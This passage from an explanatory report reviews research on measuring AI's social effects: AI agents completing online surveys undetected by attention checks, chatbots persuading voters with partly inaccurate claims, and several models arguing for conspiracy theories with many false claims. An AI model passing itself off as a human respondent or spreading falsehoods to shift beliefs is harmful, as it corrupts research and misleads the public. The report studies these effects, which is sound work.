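All these remedies assume that people are trying to answer. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested that assumption on 11,114 American adults in an opt-in poll, which accepts people who sign up online. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist. Overall, 18% failed at least one of four such trap questions.

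Some of these people say yes to almost anything. Before any screening, 7% of the sample answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. Suppose only 3% of genuine respondents believe that vaccines contain microchips, but another 7% of the sample agree with every statement. The poll's estimate will then be about 10%, more than three times the true figure. Discernment is a safer measure because people who agree with everything add as much to the average for true statements as to the average for false ones. They still make any effect look smaller.

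Mercer compared three ways to remove bogus respondents. Trap questions cut the 7% figure to 1%. A commercial prescreening service cut it to 2%, but would have excluded nearly half the sample. Keeping only people whose name and address matched a voter register raised the figure to 12%, because most of the people this excluded for refusing to give their details were genuine.

Bogus survey answers can also create a false trend. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, reported that the share of people in England and Wales who went to church at least monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, the charity withdrew its report after the polling company YouGov found fraudulent answers in the 2024 data.

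The British Social Attitudes survey, which selects addresses at random, had never shown a revival. According to NatCen's *No revival in sight*, the share of adults who attended a Christian service every week fell from 8% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. Some of that fall may be due to the survey's move in 2020 from face-to-face interviews to mainly online questionnaires, because people may be more willing to claim they go to church when an interviewer is in the room. Even so, a researcher who tried to explain the revival, perhaps by what young people were watching online, would have been explaining something that probably never happened.

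### AI programs that take surveys

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that a language model could take surveys without being noticed. Westwood gave OpenAI's o4-mini a prompt of about 500 words, an invented identity with an age, education and home state, and a memory of its earlier answers. The model made 10 errors in 6,000 attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who aren't reading. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that few humans could do, such as writing out part of the US Constitution word for word. Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a typical survey pays $1.50.

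A small number of fake responses can reverse a close poll, because ten fake supporters of the trailing candidate cancel a ten-person lead among real respondents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed who was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents.

Experiments are vulnerable in another way, because a language model can guess the hypothesis and answer accordingly. Westwood repeated an experiment that asks people whether they would support an American military strike on a country. Among human participants, support was 50% if the country was not a democracy and 41% if it was, a gap of 9 points. Among simulated participants, support was 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points. If simulated participants made up 5% of a sample, they would raise the measured gap from 9 points to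 about 10. At 1%, they would hardly matter unless the true effect was very small.

Westwood didn't try to measure how common these programs are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that he showed only that a program can complete a survey when someone gives it the link. To do damage in practice, it would also need an account on a survey panel and a believable history there. Westwood produced most of his answers without even using the part of the program that operates the survey page. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that he withheld his code, but he states in his manuscript that he published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

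Two 2026 studies that estimated how many survey respondents are automated got very different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, whose lead author, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected automation in 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on every other platform. The automated respondents on Mechanical Turk seemed to be mostly scripted bots rather than AI chatbots, because their answers were poor, whereas chatbots gave better answers than humans did. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform.

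The higher figures probably include many humans, since a careless person can fail a test meant for machines. The lower figures depend on a detector that Prolific built and paid to have tested. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood said outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector. The evidence so far suggests that autonomous programs were rare on the better-run panels in early 2026. Gordon said he could not confidently predict the situation even a couple of months ahead.

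People who get help from a chatbot are easier to study. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the chat histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched the histories with 712,930 studies those people had completed on Prolific. The result depends heavily on whether one counts people or completed studies.

| What Sehgal and colleagues counted | Share |
|---|---|
| People who said they had ever used AI on a study | 11.3% |
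| The same, estimated from the list experiment | 14.2% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users whose histories showed at least one use | 68.4% |
| Completed studies in which those users had help from ChatGPT | 1.0% |

About 63% of the people in the survey also used ChatGPT weekly. If 68.4% of these weekly users had used it on a study, at least 43% of the whole sample should have said so. Perhaps many people won't admit it even anonymously, or don't count a single question as help. The 68.4% figure may also be too high. Each person had completed about 1,750 studies on average, so even a very small false-positive rate could wrongly classify many people as users. The 1.0% figure is less sensitive to such errors, but it misses any help from other chatbots.

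Survey companies have added more checks. In May 2025, before Westwood's article, Prolific introduced a check for AI-written answers that looks for signs such as pasted text and switching between browser tabs. It added a check for automated programs in February 2026. CloudResearch requires people on its Connect panel to match a selfie to a government identity document, and it monitors mouse movements and typing. An identity check can deter honest people who value their privacy, and it doesn't prove that the person who passed it answered the questions.

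Prolific's check for AI-written answers doesn't cover ratings, multiple-choice questions or exact answers, but half of the AI-assisted studies that Sehgal and colleagues found involved these. In all 60 cases where the instructions had banned AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay, they paid. Dutwin (2026), in *The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research*, points out that the companies have published little evidence that their defences work. He recommends recruiting people by post from a list of real addresses, as the panel he directs does. This is the safest method, but it is much slower and more expensive.

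Replacing human respondents with AI-simulated ones would not solve the problem. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

### Estimating how much text AI wrote

Researchers who study public discourse often measure text instead, using a detector that labels each document as human or AI-written. The share it flags is not the share that AI wrote, because the detector misses some AI texts and raises false alarms on human ones:

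flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Rearranging gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 11% of newspaper articles and catches 90% of AI-written ones.

| False-alarm rate | Calculation | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | (11 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) | about 10% |
| 8% | (11 − 8) ÷ (90 − 8) | about 4% |
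| 11% | (11 − 11) ÷ (90 − 11) | 0% |

With a false-alarm rate of 8%, the detector would flag 110 of every 1,000 articles, including 77 written by humans. When AI texts are uncommon, the false-alarm rate therefore matters more than anything else. Researchers can estimate it by running the detector on similar texts from before November 2022, though human writing may have changed since then.

A change over time is easier to estimate than a level. If the share of text flagged as AI-written rises from 11% to 20%, the true share rises by about 10 points if the detector's false-alarm rate is 2% and by about 11 points if it is 8%. This works only if the detector's error rates stay the same, and they may not, because companies release new models and people learn to disguise AI text.

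The same correction applies to survey-takers. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2.4% of people who took the tests in person failed them. If the tests catch every AI program, the lowest failure rate on any platform, 6%, implies that about 4% of that platform's respondents were AI. But people at home are probably less attentive than people under observation, and if 6% of them fail by mistake, the platform may have had no AI respondents. Retraction Watch reports that Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. Zero false alarms in 124 surveys is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%, so the 1% or less of respondents it flagged on most platforms could all be human.

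Companies often advertise precision, the share of flagged texts that AI wrote, but this figure changes from one setting to another with the share of texts that come from AI. Prolific reports 98.7% precision and a 0.6% false-alarm rate for its check on written answers. Suppose that in ordinary use 10 of 1,000 answers come from AI and the check catches all 10. It will also flag about 6 of the 990 human answers, so its precision will be 63%. The 98.7% must come from a test with a much higher share of AI answers.

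Another method counts words that language models overuse, such as the 796 that Bekkerman and colleagues identified in scientific papers, and needs no labels for individual documents. Suppose a word appeared in 2% of abstracts before 2022 and would have stayed at 2%, but now appears in 12%. Then AI must have been used to write or edit at least 10% of abstracts, even if it puts the word in every one. If it uses the word in only 40% of them, the share is (12 − 2) ÷ (40 − 2), or about 26%. The 10% is a fairly safe minimum, but the 26% depends on how often models use the word, which differs between models and changes when companies update them. Even the minimum may be too high if people begin to use the word themselves after reading it in AI-written text.

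Estimates of AI use in written survey answers vary widely, as do the methods behind them. In a 2024 Prolific sample that Westwood cites, 34.3% of people said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. In Mercer's November 2024 poll, researchers who read the answers judged that 1% were probably AI-written. Some of the difference arises because the first figure counts people who have ever used AI, and they may have written most of their answers without it. Mercer also acknowledges that readers may have missed well-disguised AI text.

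None of these methods measures belief. Someone who uses ChatGPT to tidy up a letter opposing a new road still opposes the road, and someone persuaded by a chatbot may write in their own words. AI can also hide what people think. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researcher Janet Xu warns that if employees use AI to answer a survey about diversity, their answers could make it falsely appear that everyone gets along, because AI tends to write nice things about every group.

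### Wikipedia's missing readers

Measuring traffic, the number of times people open a page, requires websites to decide which visitors are people, although it seems more objective than surveys or text. In May 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, noticed unusually heavy traffic from Brazil and found that it came from bots that imitated human readers. Human visits had appeared fairly steady, but after the foundation revised its bot filter, the new counts showed a drop of about 8%, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*.

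A fairly small error in filtering out bots was enough to hide the fall in human page views. According to slides from the Wikimedia Foundation, bots account for 35 of every 100 page views, which leaves 65 human views. If those 65 are 8% fewer than a year earlier, about 6 have been lost. A filter that wrongly counted 6 of the 35 bot views as human, or roughly one in six, would have shown no change.

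The revised figure may instead overstate the fall. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that the foundation applied the new filter to traffic from March to August 2025 and compared the result with the same months of 2024. If the old filter also missed some disguised bots in 2024, the count for that year was too high and the real fall was smaller than 8%. The foundation would have to apply the same filter to both years to avoid this, which may be impossible if it no longer has detailed records for 2024. The foundation named AI search and social media as likely causes of the fall, but testing that requires a comparison with pages or countries that AI affected less.

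Page views are a good measure of how many people Wikipedia reaches, but even a perfect count of human readers would not measure what they know. Someone who reads the height of Mont Blanc in an AI Overview learns the same fact without opening Wikipedia, so traffic falls without any loss of knowledge. Someone else may read the article and remember nothing, or not believe it. To find out whether the people who stopped visiting now know less, a researcher would have to quiz them.

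## Survey experiments: what a short conversation with an AI changes

Most of the evidence that AI can change political opinions comes from survey experiments in which people answer a question, talk with a chatbot for a few minutes and answer the question again. These trials are quick and use random assignment, but a conversation that a researcher arranges differs in several ways from one that people start on their own.

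### How a conversation trial works

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran a typical trial before the American presidential election of 2024. It had five steps:

1. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris (0) and Donald Trump (100), and said how likely they were to vote and for whom.
2. They chose what mattered most to them from a list of 19 policy issues or 19 personal qualities, and explained why.
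3. The researchers assigned them at random to a chatbot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump.
4. They had three rounds of conversation with it, which took about eight minutes, and then answered the same questions again.
5. More than a month later, the researchers contacted them for a third set of answers.

The first rating makes the trial more precise. Voters' ratings differ from each other far more than a short chat could change any of them, and a researcher who knows each person's first rating can remove most of that variation.

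Random assignment identifies the average difference between talking with one chatbot and talking with the other. It doesn't identify the effect of a chatbot compared with no conversation, because everyone in this trial talked with a chatbot. In a Canadian version of the trial, people whose chatbot argued for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, were 9.8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people whose chatbot argued for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney. Compared with its own earlier answers, the Poilievre group was only 7.2 points more likely to say so. The other 2.6 points imply that the Carney chatbot drew people away from Poilievre.

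The before-and-after figure is closer to what most readers mean by an effect, but it doesn't come from a randomised comparison, so it may include second thoughts and demand effects (participants giving the answers they think the researchers want). *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, dealt with this by adding a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

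### Chatbots that argued for candidates

The American trial had 2,306 participants (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on the 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, put the American effect at "a couple of percentage points" in Scientific American. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

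The table shows the effects on how people said they would vote. Each figure is the difference between the group whose chatbot argued for the candidate and the group whose chatbot argued for the rival.

| Country | Candidate | Difference, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
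| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

One possible reason for the smaller American effects is that nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade when they knew less about the candidates.

A shift in preference may not change a person's vote, since someone who moves from 90 to 86 on the scale still prefers Trump. The American chatbots changed voting intentions partly by encouraging people who already agreed with them. The chatbot for Trump raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and the one for Harris raised her supporters' by 2.4. These results are all stated intentions, and a referee in the study's *Peer Review File* (2025) objected that nobody had measured real behaviour,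 such as turnout or donations.

In Canada, the researchers also told some chatbots to argue without facts or evidence. The before-and-after gain for Poilievre was 2.5 points with this version, compared with 7.2 points without the restriction. Because the researchers assigned this version at random, the comparison is good evidence that much of the persuasive effect came from factual claims, at least when the chatbots argued for Poilievre.

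The chatbots made some inaccurate claims, and those that argued for the right-wing candidate made more of them in all three countries. An AI model checked the claims, and Waldron notes that the researchers validated it against professional fact-checkers. But it also scored some opinions. It gave 0 out of 100 to a paragraph praising Trump's integrity and to one praising Harris's openness, partly because both were one-sided. The scores therefore measure some mixture of falsehood and bias.

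### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three much larger experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and a model then tried to move them towards a position the researchers chose. People who talked with GPT-4o moved about 9 points further than the control group. The table shows how much various changes added.

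| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message it wrote | 2.9 |
| Extra training for persuasion (two open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

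The last row is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring its arguments to each of them. The advantage of conversation is less settled. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were "not clearly more persuasive than a generic message". The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since detecting a three-point gap takes a large sample.

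Across eight styles of argument, each additional factual claim a model made was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomised the style, not the number of claims, so other differences between the styles may also have affected persuasion. The correlation of 0.77 is also very uncertain because there were only eight styles (95% range 0.09 to 0.99).

Changes that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When told to rely on information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system with every persuasive feature combined would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points, with about 30% of its claims being inaccurate.

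The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. One version of a model made slightly more false claims than another but was no more persuasive. A model that has to supply 25 facts may run out of good ones, as Rand suggests in Waldron's article.

### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

The trials on elections and policy mostly concern attitudes, where there is often no correct answer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested beliefs, nearly all of them false, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could take part. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against the theory.

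The first three of their four studies used versions of GPT-4o. The table gives the average change in belief.

| Version of GPT-4o | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the model was about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. However, very large changes were more often corrections. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory when the model argued against it, while 7% moved that far towards it when the model argued for it.

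The studies had no group without a persuasive conversation, so the split between the two columns depends on the assumption that people's answers would otherwise have stayed the same. In the first study, random assignment establishes that the two groups ended up about 26 points apart, but not that the model was equally strong in both directions. If answering the question twice had made people 2 points more sceptical, the true effects would be +15.6 and −10.1, and the misleading version would have been clearly stronger. Costello and colleagues left out the control group because in earlier trials like these, people who talked with an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

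Instructing the model to be accurate cut its misleading effect by roughly two-thirds. This was partly because in 15% of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory as assigned, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it was still less persuasive than without the instruction. The estimate of the reduction comes from comparing separately recruited samples, with average ages of 59 and 48, which is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. But the effect of arguing against the theory hardly changed between the samples, so differences between them probably don't explain much of the reduction.

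An accurate model could still mislead. With the instruction, only 6% of its claims for the theories were false, yet belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points. A model can present true but suggestive facts and omit the context that would explain them. An audit that checks claims one at a time would miss this.

The fourth study compared newer models from four companies. These are the results when the researchers asked the models to argue for a conspiracy theory:

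| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, so people who talked with it became less likely to believe them. The claim that "AI spreads conspiracy theories when asked" was therefore true of three leading models in early 2026 but not of GPT-5.2. Claude had the largest effect of the four but made half as many false claims as Grok or Gemini, which again suggests that persuasion doesn't depend on the number of false claims.

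The results were different for what people said they would post. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for a theory, that share rose by only about 9 points with each model, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, so a study of social media posts could miss much of a harmful effect on belief.

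### Warning people about bias

Participants in most of these trials had little reason to distrust the chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) gave some participants a reason to distrust it. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, then tried to persuade them of the economists' view.

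Before the conversation, a quarter of participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Another quarter read the same claim, read that OpenAI's chief executive had links to that party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its politicians. A third group read a general warning that AI can be biased, and the rest saw only a waiting screen.

With no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% range: 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. The general warning made no detectable difference. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more.

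The 28% reduction may be an underestimate. Everyone in the trial had expressed at least moderate agreement with the mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have given a lower answer the second time without any conversation. If that accounted for 0.20 points of the drop in every group, the chatbot's own effect would be 1.00 without a warning and 0.66 with the stronger one, a reduction of 34%.

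This result also affects how to read the election trials. The instructions in the American trial described the chatbot as neutral, and participants learned only at the end what it had really been told to do. Nature Asia, however, reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A campaign chatbot that openly carried the candidate's name might persuade fewer opponents.

### How long the changes last

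Lin and colleagues estimated that 34% of the American effect on candidate preference remained after more than a month, based on how much of each person's immediate change was still present at the follow-up. The estimate falls to 25% if we assume that the 16% of people who did not return had all gone back to their original opinion.

This method can show persistence where there is none. Suppose nobody's opinion ever changes, but each rating is a little too high or too low by chance. Someone whose first rating was 6 points too high will, on average, seem to have dropped 6 points both after the conversation and a month later. If all three ratings contain small random errors of the same size, the calculation gives a persistence of about 50% even though the chatbot had no effect. Adjusting for the first rating, as the researchers did, doesn't solve this. The simulations they used to test their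 method included no such errors in the first two ratings.

It is safer to compare the randomised groups again at the follow-up. In that comparison, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, but it was no longer statistically significant. The group whose chatbot had argued for Harris was still 3.0 points more likely to say they would vote for her (95% range 0.4 to 5.5), while the two groups were equally likely to say they would vote for Trump. The American effect may well have lasted, but this trial was too small to tell.

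Hackenburg and colleagues provide better evidence. In their first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month.

Nobody knows how long the false beliefs in the conspiracy studies would have lasted, because leaving them uncorrected would have been unethical. Everyone who talked with a misleading model immediately went on to talk with another model that corrected the false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Few people misled in ordinary life can expect a correction like this one, which came within minutes and addressed each false claim in turn.

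### Paid participants, chosen topics and missing rivals

A referee in the *Peer Review File* pointed out that people who agree to talk with a chatbot in a survey may be more open to its arguments than voters in a real campaign, who are often distracted or cynical. Hackenburg and colleagues' results partly address this concern, because participants continued for seven exchanges on average even though they could stop after two for the same fee. People evidently find these conversations interesting enough to finish, but they might not start one without being paid. Rand himself calls getting them to do so "a high bar to clear".

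Another objection is that researchers told the models to persuade, which most people don't ask a chatbot to do. Beliefs can change without that instruction, but probably by less. In the UK comparison of chatbots with web search, the average ratings of people who used a chatbot for research changed by only 2% to 3% of the scale. The persuasion trials are therefore better evidence of how much a campaign or company could change beliefs with a chatbot than of the effects of ordinary use.

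Real users also choose their own topics. Participants in the conspiracy studies did name the theory themselves, but the researchers excluded anyone who already firmly believed or rejected it. The gap between arguing for and arguing against a theory depended heavily on the topic. It was 39 points for theories that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were an inside job and 18 points for theories about Area 51, an American military base. The average effect in a trial may therefore be far from the average across the topics people bring to a chatbot at home.

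Competing messages can make a large difference to persuasion. The partisan warning cut it by about a quarter, and the correction in the conspiracy studies more than reversed the persuasion there. But neither trial reproduced the conditions of a real campaign, in which opponents respond to each other and a voter may hear dozens of messages from both sides over several months.

Finally, results become outdated as companies replace their models, and even the direction of the change is hard to predict. Three of the four newer models in the conspiracy studies persuaded people at least as well as GPT-4o had, while the fourth mostly refused to mislead them. General findings, such as the importance of factual claims, are likely to hold up longer than the exact numbers.

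### From a trial to a public

A simple calculation gives a first idea of what a trial's result would mean for a whole electorate:

average change = share of voters reached × effect on each of them × share of the effect that lasts

About 13% of American adults used chatbots to get news in early 2026. If each of them had one conversation that moved them 4 points on the 100-point scale towards the same candidate, and the whole effect lasted, the average across all voters would move by 0.13 × 4 = 0.52 points. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

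| Assumption | Calculation | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.13 × 4 | 0.52 |
| A third of the effect lasts until the vote | 0.52 ÷ 3 | 0.17 |
| The effect is 2 points, because the chatbot hardly moves people who already agree | 0.13 × 2 | 0.26 |
| 60% of conversations favour one candidate and 40% favour the other | 0.52 × (0.6 − 0.4) | 0.10 |
| The effect is 10 points, as among opposition voters in Canada and Poland | 0.13 × 10 | 1.30 |
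| Chatbots reach half of all voters | 0.5 × 4 | 2.00 |

If the three assumptions that reduce the effect all hold, the average moves by less than 0.02 points. The least realistic assumption in the starting case is that all 13% talk with a chatbot that argues for the same candidate. People who get news from chatbots mostly use general-purpose ones, which no campaign controls. A company that owned a popular chatbot could come much closer to the starting case by instructing it to favour one side.

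The people a chatbot reaches may also differ from the people in the trials. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade, which would lower the estimate, and that people who trusted AI were easier to persuade, which would raise it. Further conversations could add to the effect or only repeat arguments the person has already heard. The calculation also leaves out anyone who hears the chatbot's arguments from a friend.

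Points on the preference scale and percentages of the vote are different units, so a half-point shift does not mean half a percent of the vote. In the American trial, the chatbot for Harris raised the share of people who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points compared with their earlier answers. If it had reached 13% of voters, her share would have risen by about 0.3 percentage points (0.13 × 2.1), which could decide only a very close election.

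Waldron reports that the 3.9-point effect was roughly four times as large as the effects of campaign adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. But adverts reach people who never asked to see them. An advert with a quarter of the effect would move the average as far by reaching 52% of voters as the AI conversation would by reaching 13%.

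## Field experiments: changing access to AI in everyday life

In a field experiment, the researcher changes people's access to AI and then leaves them to use it, or not, in their ordinary lives. Participants in a persuasion trial, by contrast, discuss politics with a chatbot because a researcher pays them to. There are four main ways to randomize access in a field experiment.

| Design | What the researcher randomises | Whom the result describes |
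|---|---|---|
| Hide a feature | Whether software removes something, such as AI Overviews, from a person's screen | People who already use the product |
| Give access | Whether a person gets a chatbot, or permission to use one | People who use a chatbot when they can |
| Encourage use | Whether a person gets free data, reminders or prizes for using one | People who respond to the encouragement |
| Pay people to stop | Whether a person has to give up AI for a time | Users who will accept the payment |

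The designs measure different effects. Hiding AI Overviews from regular Google users shows the effect of losing one feature but keeping everything else, including ChatGPT, while giving a chatbot to people who have never had one shows how it affects beginners.

### Hiding AI Overviews

In January 2026, Agarwal and Sen (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026) recruited Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install an extension that recorded their searches and clicks. The extension randomly assigned 1,065 people to three groups for two weeks. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed each AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure,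 so few of them could have guessed what the researchers wanted to find.

Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people clicked an average of 0.38 non-advert links to outside websites when they could see the Overview and 0.61 when the extension hid it. The other 58% of searches served as a placebo test, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The averages there were 0.63 and 0.66, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

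The same result can sound larger or smaller depending on which group is the base. The percentages below come from the paper's rounded averages.

| Outcome | Overview shown | Overview hidden | Effect of showing it | Effect of hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, where Google produced an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | −38% | +61% |
| Share of those searches with no click | 0.72 | 0.54 | +33% | −25% |
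| Clicks per search, where the Overview was at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 | −47% | +88% |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | −19% | +23% |

In the revised figures from *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), showing an Overview reduced clicks by 39.8% and increased searches without a click by 34.5%. Both percentages apply only to searches for which Google produced an Overview. In an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal described the 40% fall as "conditional on a search happening", which a listener could easily take to mean any search. Across all searches, clicks fell by 19%, which includes the small chance difference in the placebo searches. Without that difference, showing Overviews reduced clicks by about 0.42 × 0.24 = 0.10 per search, or 16%.

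Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page. Overviews lower down made no difference to clicks, but Google chose where each one appeared, so the two groups of searches may also have differed in other ways.

Agarwal and Sen also conclude that Overviews don't affect how often people search, but this conclusion is less certain. Over the two weeks, the control group averaged 98 searches and the group without Overviews averaged 5 fewer, with a standard error of 8.6. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 22 fewer searches to 12 more.

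The effect on clicks looks reliable. After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the two groups, and Sen told Seufert that clicks again rose when the extension hid the Overviews, though only about 60% of participants still had the extension by then.

### What clicks leave out

At the end of the two weeks, people who lost the Overviews and people who kept them gave nearly identical ratings for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Agarwal acknowledged in the interview that people might forget a small gain in convenience by the time they are surveyed. The questions could detect a large change, since people sent to AI Mode gave clearly lower ratings, even though many of those who disliked it had probably already left the study.

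Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that the revised results show no difference, with or without Overviews, in how long people stayed on the pages they opened or how often they left at once. This doesn't support Google's claim that Overviews send websites better visitors, since such visitors should have stayed longer. Links inside the Overviews attracted about 8% of all clicks.

The experiment is good evidence that many people stop looking once they see an answer, and so consult fewer sources. Before the trial, Agarwal and Sen registered clicks, scrolling and time spent on pages as their main outcomes (*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, 2026). But clicks, like Wikipedia's page views, can't show whether people end up knowing less. If a summary contains one of the unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found in their audit, a reader who doesn't click has less chance of discovering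 the mistake. A quiz at the end of the two weeks could have tested for this, though 770 people would probably have been too few to detect a small effect on knowledge.

### Giving students a chatbot

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested knowledge in a setting between a laboratory and ordinary study. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on their computer. The others could use the web and the library but not AI. Everyone then took a five-question test without help, and came back about a week later for a ten-question test.

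| | Without AI | With AI allowed | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56.3% | 63.0% | 6.7 points | 0.27 |
| Test a week later | 49.5% | 54.6% | 5.1 points | 0.27 |

The differences are a third of a question on the first test and half a question on the second, and both are statistically significant. Students' ratings of their own knowledge were almost the same in the two groups, so relying only on people's own reports of how much they had learned would have missed the effect.

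Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could explain up to about a third of the gain on the first test, because students who had been allowed AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during it. The second test is better evidence because it came a week later and nobody was allowed AI during that session.

How students used the chatbot also matters, but we can't tell from the trial how much. Students who mostly had it explain things showed a gain of 0.29 standard deviations a week later, compared with 0.19 for those who mostly had it do the work. Neither figure is statistically significant. Students also chose how to use the chatbot, and the more diligent ones may have preferred explanations.

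The voters who used BallotBot, by contrast, showed no detectable gain a week later. The students had half an hour to study one subject, with money at stake on what they remembered, while many of the voters were copying quiz questions into a chatbot.

### From the offer to the effect of use

About a third of the students who were allowed to use AI didn't use it. Leaving them out would bring back self-selection, so Contractor and Reyes compared everyone in the two groups as assigned. The difference between the groups is called the intention-to-treat effect, and it measures the effect of being allowed to use AI.

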